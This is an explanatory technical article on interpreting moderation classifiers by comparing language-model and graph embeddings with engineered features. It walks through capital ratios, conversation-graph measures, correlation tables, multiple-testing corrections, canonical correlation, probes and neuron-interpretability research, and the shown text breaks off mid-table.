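# Comparing learned embeddings with hand-engineered features to explain moderation classifiers

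## Moderation classifiers, engineered features and embeddings

A moderation classifier is a program that scores how likely something posted online is to break a rule. It may score a single message, a user account, an edit to an encyclopedia page or a whole conversation. Platforms use the score to remove or hide content, or to decide what a human moderator should look at first. The rules vary. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) defines abusive language as any language that could offend, demean or marginalize another person, from swearing to threats, while other researchers study only hate speech or only bullying. Methods for building the classifiers vary less, and researchers typically collect examples that people have labelled and fit a model to reproduce the labels.

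Many of these classifiers use a trained model to turn a message into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. No single number has a stated meaning, which makes it harder for users to appeal a decision and for anyone to check whether the classifier works as intended. One way to interpret the embedding is to compare it with engineered features, which are statistics that people define and compute by a fixed rule, such as the share of capital letters in a message or the number of people its author has been talking to. If an embedding carries the same information as a statistic with a plain meaning, the statistic may help explain the classifier, though how much it explains depends on which comparison the analyst makes.

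### One message, two classifiers

*Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour, 2025) describes two ways of classifying chat messages. One of its examples is "AUCUN RESPECT WTF?" ("no respect", then an English abbreviation), a real message from the chat of a French online game. At least one player reported the message, and a moderator confirmed that it was abusive.

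The first classifier starts from named statistics. The message has 18 characters, 13 of them distinct, and three words, the longest with seven letters. Fifteen of the characters are capitals, a capital ratio of 0.83. A program puts these and similar values in a list and passes it to a support vector machine (SVM), which treats each message as a point whose coordinates are the features and fits a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the abusive examples and the rest. If the boundary is a flat plane, each named feature has one weight that an analyst can look up. A curved boundary has no such weights, so a classifier with named inputs can still be hard to interpret.

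The second classifier starts from a language model, which splits the text into words or pieces of words and computes a vector for each. To get one vector for the whole message, called its embedding, Cécillon and colleagues average the word vectors or, with some models, take the vector of a special marker that the model places at the start of every text. One French language model they use, the large version of CamemBERT, produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The final part of the classifier, the classifier head, then turns the embedding into a score. The head is again an SVM.

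*LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a multilingual moderation classifier that keeps a pre-trained embedding model frozen and trains only a small network of 0.85 million parameters on top. The network has one head for each of six kinds of harm and another for safe or unsafe. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) likewise includes a baseline that passes fixed embeddings of 768 numbers to standard classifiers. Other developers fine-tune, which means they adjust the language model itself on labelled abuse. The difference matters for interpretation because a frozen general-purpose embedding can contain a good deal of information unrelated to abuse.

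Some systems mix the two approaches. Wikipedia's volunteers have long relied on ORES, a service that scores edits using lists of bad and informal words and data about the page, the edit and the editor. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor that runs fine-tuned language models over the changed text, then passes their scores and the edit's metadata to a final classifier.

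### Families of engineered features

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) sorts the features that published abuse detectors use beyond standard text representations into ten categories, including images, topics and personality traits. Four broader families are enough for comparing features with embeddings.

Surface text features describe a message as a string of characters. In *Abusive Language Detection in Online Conversations by Combining Content- and Graph-based Features*, Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2019) measure a message's length, count its letters, digits, punctuation marks and capitals, and compute the proportion of each. Two of their features target habits of abusive posters. They detect stretched words by shortening any run of more than two identical letters to two, so that "looool" becomes "lool",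 and recording how many characters the message lost. They detect pasted text by compressing the message with an algorithm that replaces strings it has already processed with short codes, then dividing the original length by the compressed length. In "AUCUN RESPECT WTF?" no pair of adjacent characters occurs twice, so compression saves nothing and the ratio is 1. A message that repeats one insult forty times would have a much higher ratio.

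Word lists and word counts make up a second family. The simplest feature is the number of words in a message that appear on a list of insults. For the example message it is 0 or 1, depending on whether the list's compiler included "WTF". Lists miss deliberate misspellings and threats in polite language. *Conversational Networks For Automatic Online Moderation* (Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example of such a threat, "Would you like to meet your maker? I can arrange that." A more flexible feature is tf-idf, which weights a word by how often it occurs in a text and how few other texts contain it. Cécillon and colleagues (2019) also train a simple classifier on the bag of words, a record of which words occur regardless of order, and use its output as another feature. This output is a borderline engineered feature because people chose the method but the weights come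 from training data, and its value is harder to interpret than a count of capitals.

User-history features describe an account's past activity. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (2015) lists posts per day, the share of posts that are replies, votes received per post, and the fractions of posts that other users reported and that moderators deleted. *Mean Birds* (Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2017), which classifies Twitter users instead of single tweets, adds account age and the time between posts. Some of these features need care when used as explanations. The fraction of deleted posts records earlier moderation, so citing it to explain a new flag mostly shows that moderators have acted against this person before.

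The fourth family, conversation graphs, describes who talks to whom. Its features are topological measures, meaning statistics of a graph or of one of its vertices.

### Measuring a five-person chat

Papegnies and colleagues represent a stretch of chat as a graph, without using the content of messages. Each vertex is a user, and each edge is an exchange between two users. Their chat log does not record whom a message is meant for, so they estimate the recipients. They slide a fixed-length window over the messages around the one they want to classify. At each step they draw a directed edge from the author of the latest message in the window to every other author in it, giving more weight to users named in the message and to those who posted most recently. Under one of their rules, the most likely recipient gets 60 percent of the weight and the others divide the remaining 40 percent in the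 same way, so three recipients get 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. The measures computed from the graph depend on these choices as well as on the conversation.

Suppose Ana posts the message in capitals, and the chat around it gives a graph with seven arrows among five people. Ana and Ben write to each other, as do Ana and Chloé. Ben also writes to Chloé, Dev writes to Ana, and Eli writes to Dev, but none of these three messages gets a reply. For simplicity, the measures below ignore the weights, and degree, closeness and coreness also ignore the direction of the arrows.

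- **Degree** is the number of people to whom a person has a direct link. Ana's is 3.
- **Closeness** is the number of other people divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. Ana is one step from Ben, Chloé and Dev and two steps from Eli, so her closeness is 4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.80.
- **PageRank** is the share of time that a random walker would spend at a person in the long run. At each step the walker follows one of the outgoing arrows with probability 0.85 (the usual setting), and otherwise jumps to any of the five people at random. For a person *v* this gives PR(*v*) = 0.15/5 + 0.85 × the sum of PR(*u*)/out(*u*) over everyone *u* who writes to *v*, where out(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*.
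- **Coreness** comes from pruning. Remove everyone with fewer than *k* links, then everyone whom this leaves with fewer than *k*, and so on. A person's coreness is the largest *k* at which they survive. With *k* = 2 Eli drops out, and then Dev, who has only one link left. Ana, Ben and Chloé remain, and *k* = 3 removes them all.
- **Reciprocity** belongs to the whole graph. It is the share of arrows that have an arrow in return, here 4 of 7, or 0.57. Some definitions count pairs instead. By that method two of the five linked pairs write in both directions, which gives 0.40.

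| Person | Degree | Closeness | PageRank | Coreness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Chloé | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Dev | 2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Eli | 1 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1 |

Ben, Chloé and Dev have the same degree. Coreness separates Dev from the other two, because Dev is outside the group whose members are all linked to each other. PageRank separates Chloé from Ben, because Ben writes to her but she does not write to him. But Ana has the highest or joint-highest value in every column. Topological measures are often correlated like this, so when an embedding appears to track one of them, it may actually be tracking another.

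In a chat, degree counts the people with whom someone exchanges messages, and Papegnies and colleagues relate coreness to the number of participants in the largest conversation a user belongs to. They compute each measure on three graphs, built from the messages before the target message, those after it, and both. The later messages contain other people's reactions, which someone who posts an abusive message cannot control, but these reactions are not available to a system that must classify a message as it is posted.

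### Held-out data and the F-measure

A model can fit the examples it has seen and fail on new ones. Researchers therefore train the model on one part of the labelled examples and measure its performance on the rest, the held-out data. Trokhymovych and colleagues train on six months of Wikipedia edits and test on the following week, which is closer to real use than a random split. They also ensure that no article has edits in both the set that trains their language models and the set that trains the final classifier. Otherwise, the classifier could benefit from what the language models had learned about particular articles.

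Suppose, for example, that a classifier is tested on 100 held-out messages, 20 of them abusive. It flags 25, and 15 of those are abusive. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive, 15 of 25, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the classifier flags, 15 of 20, or 75 percent. The F-measure is their harmonic mean, 2 × 60 × 75 / (60 + 75) = 66.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values. A classifier with a precision of 100 and a recall of 10 has an F-measure of 18.2, while an ordinary average would be 55.

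Published F-measures are not always comparable. The F-measure of 66.7 is for the abusive class alone. The same predictions give 90.3 for the non-abusive class, so the macro F-measure, which averages the two, is 78.5. Cécillon and colleagues reported scores for the abusive class in 2019 and macro scores in 2025.

### Four questions about capital letters

Several detectors include capitals as a feature because people use them to shout; Chatzakou and colleagues give this reason. Suppose an analyst finds that a classifier's scores tend to rise with the capital ratio. This finding does not establish that the classifier flagged Ana's message because she wrote it in capitals. There are four different questions here, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

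To find out whether the embedding encodes the capital ratio, the analyst trains a probe, a small model that predicts the ratio from the frozen embedding, and tests it on held-out messages. Some language models convert all text to lower case first, so their embedding of Ana's message is the same as that of "aucun respect wtf?". A probe might still do better than guessing. If angry people both swear and write in capitals, the probe can use swearing as a proxy to estimate a ratio that the model never received.

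To test whether a feature adds information about the label, the analyst trains one classifier on the embedding and another on the embedding plus the capital ratio, then compares their F-measures. With the lower-casing model, the ratio may well help if moderators more often judge a message abusive when it is written in capitals. But the original classifier still cannot respond to capitals, so any improvement would reflect only the human labels and the newly trained model. If there is no improvement, the embedding may already encode the ratio, or the ratio may add nothing once the words are known.

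*Does the classifier use the feature?* To find out, the analyst has to change either the message or something inside the model and watch the score. Imagine an embedding of only two numbers, the capital ratio *c* and a measure *h* of how hostile the wording is, from 0 to 1. If the head computes 0.3*c* + 0.7*h*, putting Ana's message in lower case lowers its score by 0.25. If the head computes *h* alone, the score does not change, even though a probe would recover *c* perfectly. Scores could still rise with the capital ratio across the whole dataset, because hostile messages tend to contain more capitals. With a real language model, lower-casing can change more than the capital ratio, because a model that distinguishes upper from lower case may split "RESPECT" and "respect" into different pieces.

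*Does the feature account for this decision?* Suppose the platform uses the head that includes capitals and flags any score above 0.5. If the wording of Ana's message has *h* = 0.8, the score is 0.81 with the capitals and 0.56 without them, so the classifier flags the message either way. If *h* = 0.5, removing the capitals lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.35, so the classifier flags the message only because of them. The classifier uses capitals to the same extent in both cases, since they add 0.25 to each score. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the capitals would decide the first case, and the classifier would not flag the second message even with them.

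## Correlating embedding dimensions with engineered features

A table of correlations is the simplest way to compare an embedding with engineered features, and it requires no new classifier. The analyst computes the embedding and the features for each message in a set, then correlates each embedding dimension with each feature across the messages. With 1,024 dimensions and 29 features, the table has 1,024 rows and 29 columns. The column for the capital ratio shows which dimensions vary with it, and each row shows which features a single dimension varies with.

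### Filling in and reading the table

The usual entry is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If *x* is the value of a dimension for one message, *y* is the value of a feature for the same message, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all messages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variance in one quantity explained by a linear fit on the other, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9 percent of the variance. The sign of the correlation usually matters little, because the model would work equally well if the embedding dimension's sign were flipped throughout.

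Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of values. The choice between the two matters for moderation features because many of them are skewed. Most chat messages contain few capitals and a handful contain little else. Here are five invented values of one dimension, with Ana's message first:

| Message | Capital ratio | Dimension | Rank by ratio | Rank by dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
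| 1 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |

Across the five messages, Pearson's coefficient between the dimension and the ratio is 0.91, and Spearman's is 0. The one message in capitals produces nearly all of the Pearson correlation. Among the other four, the dimension falls as the ratio rises. An analyst who reports both coefficients will notice such cases.

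A high correlation can also arise because the dimension and the feature both correlate with a third variable. Suppose a dimension correlates at 0.40 with the capital ratio and at 0.60 with the number of insults, and the two features correlate at 0.50 with each other. The partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of insults from both the dimension and the capital ratio, is (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)), or 0.14, so insults account for most of the original correlation. This correction works only for variables that the analyst has measured.

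The choice of messages also affects the table. *Toxic Speech and Speech Emotions* uses voice clips from an online gaming platform to test whether an emotion recogniser helps a toxicity classifier. It does not correlate embedding dimensions with features, although its subtitle mentions "intercorrelations". With the emotion recogniser, the best weighted F-measure rose only from 77.0 to 77.6. One likely reason, according to Lin and Emmanouilidou, is that the clips came from reports of rule-breaking, so most were already negative in tone. A narrow range of tone also weakens correlations. If a dimension correlates at 0.50 with negativity across a whole platform, and selecting reported clips halves the spread of negativity, the correlation in the selected clips falls to about 0.28.

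### 29,696 tests

Correlating 1,024 dimensions with 29 features produces 29,696 correlations. If an analyst has 2,545 messages and marks every correlation that is significant at the 5 percent level, the threshold is about 1.96/√2,545, or 0.039. About 1,485 correlations would pass even if the embedding were unrelated to all of the features. An analyst who then picks the twenty largest and names their dimensions can produce a convincing list from noise.

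The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. Each entry must then be significant at about the 0.0000017 level, which raises the correlation threshold from 0.039 to about 0.095. The chance of one or more false entries in the grid is then at most 5 percent.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false entries among those the analyst keeps. The analyst sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at position *k*, that is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/29,696, and keeps every entry up to that position. If *k* is 600, the cut-off is about 0.001. Chance alone would put about 30 of the 29,696 entries below it, which is 5 percent of 600.

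Engineered features overlap, so chance correlations tend to occur in groups. For example, an embedding dimension that happens to correlate with message length will also correlate with letter count. To account for this overlap, the analyst can randomly reassign the feature lists to messages, keeping each list intact, then recompute the correlation grid and record its largest entry. After a thousand shuffles, a suitable threshold is the value that only 5 percent of the recorded maxima exceed. If many messages come from the same conversation, they are not independent, and the analyst should shuffle whole conversations instead.

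None of these corrections shows whether a correlation is large enough to matter. With a million messages, the uncorrected significance threshold drops to a correlation of 0.002, so a dimension can pass it while accounting for almost none of a feature's variance.

### A feature spread over every dimension

The table can also fail to show a feature that the embedding fully contains. For example, if an embedding has 1,024 uncorrelated dimensions, each scaled to a variance of 1, then a feature equal to their sum divided by 32 also has a variance of 1, because 32² is 1,024. The feature's correlation with each dimension is only 1/32, or about 0.031, so each dimension accounts for just 1/1,024 of its variance even though the dimensions together account for all of it.

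With 2,545 messages, a correlation of 0.031 is below the uncorrected threshold of 0.039. Sampling error would push about 360 of the 1,024 dimensions above it, compared with about 51 for an unrelated feature, so an analyst who counted the significant entries in the column would notice a relationship. After the Bonferroni correction, fewer than one dimension would be expected to pass, and the analyst would conclude that the embedding is unrelated to a feature it determines exactly.

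A correlation table depends on the axes used for the embedding. In two dimensions, a feature equal to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 correlates at 0.71 with each coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the same feature coincide with one coordinate and have no correlation with the other. The rotation preserves the distances between messages, and an SVM with one of the usual boundary types would give the same scores if trained on the rotated embedding. The table can therefore change completely without any change in the classifier. Looking for the feature in the whole embedding avoids this problem.

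### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis finds the combination of embedding dimensions and the combination of features that correlate most strongly with each other. In *Learning Representations of Social Media Users*, Benton (2018) derives the method in full and uses extensions of it to build embeddings of Twitter users from their text and network. The same calculation can compare an existing embedding with a list of features.

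Let X be the table of embeddings and Y the table of features, with every column centred on zero. The method finds a list of 1,024 weights *u* and a list of 29 weights *v* that maximise the correlation between the weighted sums X*u* and Y*v*. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, up to 29 pairs in total. Cxx is the covariance matrix of the dimensions, Cyy is that of the features, and Cxy and Cyx hold the covariances between the two sets. The best *v* is the leading eigenvector of Cyy⁻¹ Cyx Cxx⁻¹ Cxy, and its eigenvalue is the square of the correlation. With only one feature, the method reduces to ordinary linear regression of that feature on the whole embedding. It would recover the evenly spread feature with a correlation of 1, and rotating the embedding would not change the result.

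This method is prone to overfitting here because Benton's solution assumes far more items than features, and 2,545 messages are not many for 1,024 dimensions. By chance alone, the best weighted sum of 1,024 dimensions accounts for about 1,024/2,544, or 40 percent, of the variance of an unrelated feature, a correlation of 0.63. If the method also chooses the best combination of 29 unrelated features, the first correlation is about 0.71. With fewer messages than dimensions, every feature would appear to fit perfectly. The analyst therefore has to fit the weights on one set of messages and compute the correlation of the two sums on another, where unrelated features give values close to 0.

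A common shortcut is to shrink the embedding first with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Benton warns that this can discard the variance the embedding shares with the engineered features, because the analysis uses only the embedding.

The weights are harder to interpret than a table of single correlations. The first pair might put a positive weight on message length, a negative weight on the number of letters, and a small positive weight on the capital ratio. When features overlap as much as these do, small changes in the data can shift weight from one to another without changing the correlation much. The result therefore supports claims about the set of features more strongly than claims about any one of them.

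### Comparing similarities between items

Another remedy is to compare messages instead of individual dimensions and test whether messages with similar embeddings also have similar features. The analyst measures how close each pair of messages is in the embedding and in the features, then correlates the two lists. For 2,545 messages there are 3,237,240 pairs. Each message occurs in 2,544 of them, so the pairs are far from independent, and a significance test has to shuffle messages instead of treating each pair as a separate observation.

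Jin, Heimann and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings*, used a simpler version on graphs, where each vertex has its own embedding. They compared two kinds of methods. Proximity methods, such as node2vec and LINE, give similar embeddings to vertices that are close together in the graph. Structural methods aim to give similar embeddings to vertices with similar patterns of links, even if they are far apart.

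Jin and colleagues computed degree, PageRank, betweenness and the clustering coefficient for every vertex. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other vertices that pass through a given vertex, and the clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. In Ana's chat, Ben and Dev both have a degree of 2, so an embedding based on degree alone would treat them as alike. However, three shortest paths between other people run through Dev, and none run through Ben. The clustering coefficient is 1 for Ben, whose two contacts know each other, and 0 for Dev, whose two contacts do not.

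For each vertex, Jin and colleagues then found the five others with the closest embeddings and averaged each measure over those five. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the vertices' own values and these averages across the whole graph. They report results for BlogCatalog, a social network with 10,312 vertices, and for a network of 399 European airports. With most structural methods, vertices with similar embeddings had similar degree and PageRank, but betweenness and clustering matched less well. In BlogCatalog, the structural method RiWalk did almost as well on betweenness and clustering as on degree, but it did not in the airport network. Role2vec, also a structural method, did poorly, as did node2vec and LINE.

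The results for degree and PageRank are effectively one result. Many of the structural methods use the degrees of a vertex and those around it as input, so a match on degree is unsurprising. The networks are also undirected, and in a connected undirected network, a random walker who never jumped would spend time at each vertex in exact proportion to its degree. An embedding that tracks degree will therefore track PageRank too. Papegnies and colleagues build weighted, directed chat graphs, where the two measures can differ, as they did for Ben and Chloé.

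Jin and colleagues also compared complete rankings. For each vertex, they ranked all the others by similarity of embedding and again by similarity of role. They then computed Kendall's coefficient, which counts the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and subtracts those they put in opposite orders. The results depended on how role similarity was defined. Node2vec and LINE did best when it meant having the same neighbours, but several structural methods did better when it meant that one vertex could take the other's place without changing the graph's shape. An analyst who says that an embedding reflects someone's "position in the conversation" therefore needs to specify which kind of position.

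Similarity also has to be defined, because in both tests cosine similarity and Euclidean distance gave different results for some methods. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, while Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths.

Similarity comparisons can miss a feature that canonical correlation would detect. If an embedding has 1,024 independent dimensions of equal variance, a feature that coincides with one of them contributes on average only 1/1,024 of the squared distance between two messages. The correlation between squared distances in the feature and in the embedding is about 1/32. A low correlation therefore means that the feature has little effect on which messages are neighbours, but a classifier could still easily recover it from the embedding.

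### When a single number has a meaning

Naming individual embedding dimensions makes sense only if something about the model favors keeping one concept on one axis. Most of the evidence on this concerns neurons rather than embedding dimensions. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each hidden unit, or neuron, in the MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to produce one number, its activation.

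For several years, many researchers thought neurons were poor units to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, and gave the example of an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional models trained to separate these concepts.

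In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) had one main job. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", and Cammarata treats this as one concept that grew. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on where the analyst sets such thresholds.

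Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two topics, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

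Other work supports part of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. It also reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The list of active neurons may therefore be long, even if each has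 a clear meaning. The inneratom-ai researchers have not yet tested the 90 percent figure.

These findings do not carry over to the dimensions of a pooled text embedding, such as the 1,024 numbers that Cécillon and colleagues obtain from CamemBERT. The axes of the MLP's hidden layer matter to the computation because the curved function acts on each neuron separately. The embedding, however, comes from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, which generally has a nonzero value in every dimension. Each dimension of the embedding therefore combines contributions from many neurons and from other parts of the model.

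A neuron might respond only to insults and have an output vector of length 1, spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions. It would then add 1/32 of its activation to each dimension. If one token in a twenty-token message is an insult, averaging over the tokens reduces this to 1/640. The neuron has a clear meaning, but a correlation table of the embedding could fail to show it for the same reason that it failed to show the evenly spread feature. A few dimensions may still have a readable meaning, because parts of a transformer treat the axes of the residual stream separately, but the analyst has to show this for each one.

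An analyst with access to the model's internals could correlate features with neuron activations instead. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But testing neurons makes the multiple-testing problem much larger. Based on counts from inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Correlating them with 29 features would take nearly 39 million tests, of which about 1.9 million would pass the 5 percent level by chance.

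## Predicting engineered features from an embedding

A probe predicts one engineered feature from all dimensions of an embedding. It can therefore recover a feature spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, which a table of correlations with individual dimensions would miss, and it doesn't require any single dimension to be interpretable. But because a probe is itself a trained model, it can score well by memorising its training examples or using a proxy for the feature, or badly because it had too few examples.

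### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose an analyst has 2,545 messages and wants to know whether an embedding of 1,024 numbers encodes the capital ratio. The analyst keeps the language model's weights fixed and computes each message's embedding once. A few lines of code compute the capital ratios, so the probe needs no human labels. The analyst sets aside 764 messages for testing and fits the probe to the other 1,781.

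For a numeric feature the usual probe is ridge regression, which predicts ŷ = b + w·x from an embedding x. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ(y − b − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error over the training messages. The second penalises large weights, with strength λ. If every column is centred on zero, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the same method for categories, with a column of zeros and ones for each category. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a message contains a listed insult, an analyst can use logistic regression, which predicts the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w·x)) and minimises the sum of −log(probability given to the true answer), plus the same penalty. In both cases the analyst picks λ by trying several values on part of the training messages.

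The score for a numeric feature is the held-out R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Both sums run over the test messages, and ȳ is the average of their true values. If three test messages have ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the probe predicts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, R² is 1 − 0.02/0.14, or about 0.86. A probe that scores 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and a probe that scores below 0 is worse.

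As with canonical correlation, a score on the training messages would be misleading. With no penalty, 1,024 dimensions of pure noise fitted to 1,781 messages give an average R² of 1,024/1,780, or about 0.57. If the noise is normally distributed, the same fit has an R² of about −1.4 on new messages. A strong penalty brings the R² on new messages close to 0.

All messages from a conversation should go on the same side of the train-test split, because they are not independent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does the same with sentences built from the same template. Even with such a split, a probe may not work on other datasets. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports this failure for probes that predict the proficiency level of language learners' essays.

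### Topological measures from graph embeddings

*Exploring the Semantic Content of Unsupervised Graph Embeddings* (Bonner, Kureshi and colleagues, 2018) is the most extensive test of this kind on topological measures. It compares five ways of embedding the vertices of a graph. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and trains a model to predict which vertices occur near each other on a walk, as if the walks were sentences. Two versions of node2vec bias the walks, one towards distant vertices and the other towards nearby ones. The Poincaré disk method also uses walks but places each vertex on a curved two-dimensional surface. SDNE passes each vertex's list of links through a deep network that compresses and then reconstructs it.

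The seven measures were degree, degree centrality (degree divided by the number of vertices), the number of triangles a vertex belongs to, the local clustering coefficient, eigenvector centrality, PageRank and betweenness. Eigenvector centrality gives each vertex a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. If we ignore the direction of the arrows in Ana's chat and set Ana's score to 1, Ben and Chloé score 0.82, Dev 0.57 and Eli 0.26. Dev has as many contacts as Ben but scores lower because one of them is Eli, who has a low score.

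Bonner and colleagues used six networks with between 1,005 and 27,770 vertices: connections in a fly's brain, citations, emails, flight routes, ratings among Bitcoin traders and Facebook friendships. Most vertices have low values on most measures, so the team took logarithms and sorted the values into six bins, which correspond roughly to orders of magnitude. They compared five classifiers and chose a neural network with one hidden layer as the probe, which predicted each vertex's bin from its embedding.

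| Measure | Recovery across the six networks | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Varied widely, with no clear pattern | High on the Bitcoin network |
| Degree centrality | Almost the same as degree | High on the Bitcoin network |
| Triangles | Partial | Highest on the Bitcoin network |
| Local clustering | Better than triangles | SDNE had the best macro F-measure on emails and citations |
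| Eigenvector centrality | Best of the seven | High on many networks |
| PageRank | Lower than eigenvector centrality | High on the Bitcoin and fly-brain networks |
| Betweenness | Lower on average than the two measures above | SDNE had the best macro F-measure on the fly brain and citations |

Degree and degree centrality should count as one result because they differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when the bins have equal width on a logarithmic scale. Some of the high scores on the Bitcoin network may come from crowded bins, since a probe can often be right by predicting the most crowded one.

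For three measures on the Facebook network, Bonner and colleagues report how far each probe improved on always guessing the most frequent bin. These are the percentages of vertices that the chosen probe placed correctly:

| Measure | Most frequent bin | DeepWalk | SDNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 30.0 | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| Triangles | 30.3 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 30.7 | 62.9 | 28.6 |

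DeepWalk's embeddings barely helped predict degree but doubled the accuracy for eigenvector centrality, where the probe's errors were usually off by one bin. With SDNE, the probe did worse than the guess on all three measures. Even the best of the five classifiers beat the guess only on eigenvector centrality, with 31.6 percent accuracy.

Bonner and colleagues conclude that the embeddings approximate known topological measures, especially eigenvector centrality. Part of that result has a simpler explanation. Linked vertices tend to have similar eigenvector centrality, because each vertex's score depends on its neighbours' scores, and DeepWalk and node2vec place linked vertices close together. An embedding that recorded only which cluster a vertex belongs to might therefore predict eigenvector centrality quite well. Comparing the embeddings' predictions with those from cluster membership alone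 would test this.

Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, ran a stricter test, using linear regression to predict exact values instead of bins. They averaged the held-out R² over 50 random splits. The table gives the lowest and highest of these averages across five networks for four of their seven embedding methods.

| Embedding | Degree | Clustering coefficient | PageRank |
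|---|---|---|---|
| SINr-NR | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.003 to 0.247 | 0.949 to 0.991 |
| HOPE | 0.741 to 0.990 | −0.493 to 0.126 | 0.346 to 0.959 |
| DeepWalk | −0.122 to 0.419 | −0.015 to 0.325 | −0.191 to 0.347 |
| LouvainNE | −5.183 to 0.144 | −35.379 to 0.052 | −0.271 to 0.039 |

The near-perfect scores for SINr-NR, a method that Prouteau and colleagues designed, are unsurprising. It divides the network into communities and records how each vertex's links are distributed among them, so degree is almost an input. The clustering coefficient was hard to predict from every embedding, and no method scored above 0.344 on any network. Bonner and colleagues predicted it more successfully, but their probe could fit nonlinear relationships and only had to predict which bin a value fell in. Whether an embedding "encodes" clustering therefore depends on which test the analyst uses.

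### Surface statistics from text embeddings

For text, *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduces ten probing tasks, two of which concern surface statistics. In one, the probe predicts which of six length ranges a sentence falls into. In the other, it predicts which of 1,000 chosen words a sentence contains, where each sentence contains exactly one. Each task has 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences. The last four rows of the table use the same recurrent network, which processes a sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value in each dimension.

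| Representation | Length, % correct | Word content, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent class | 20.0 | 0.5 |
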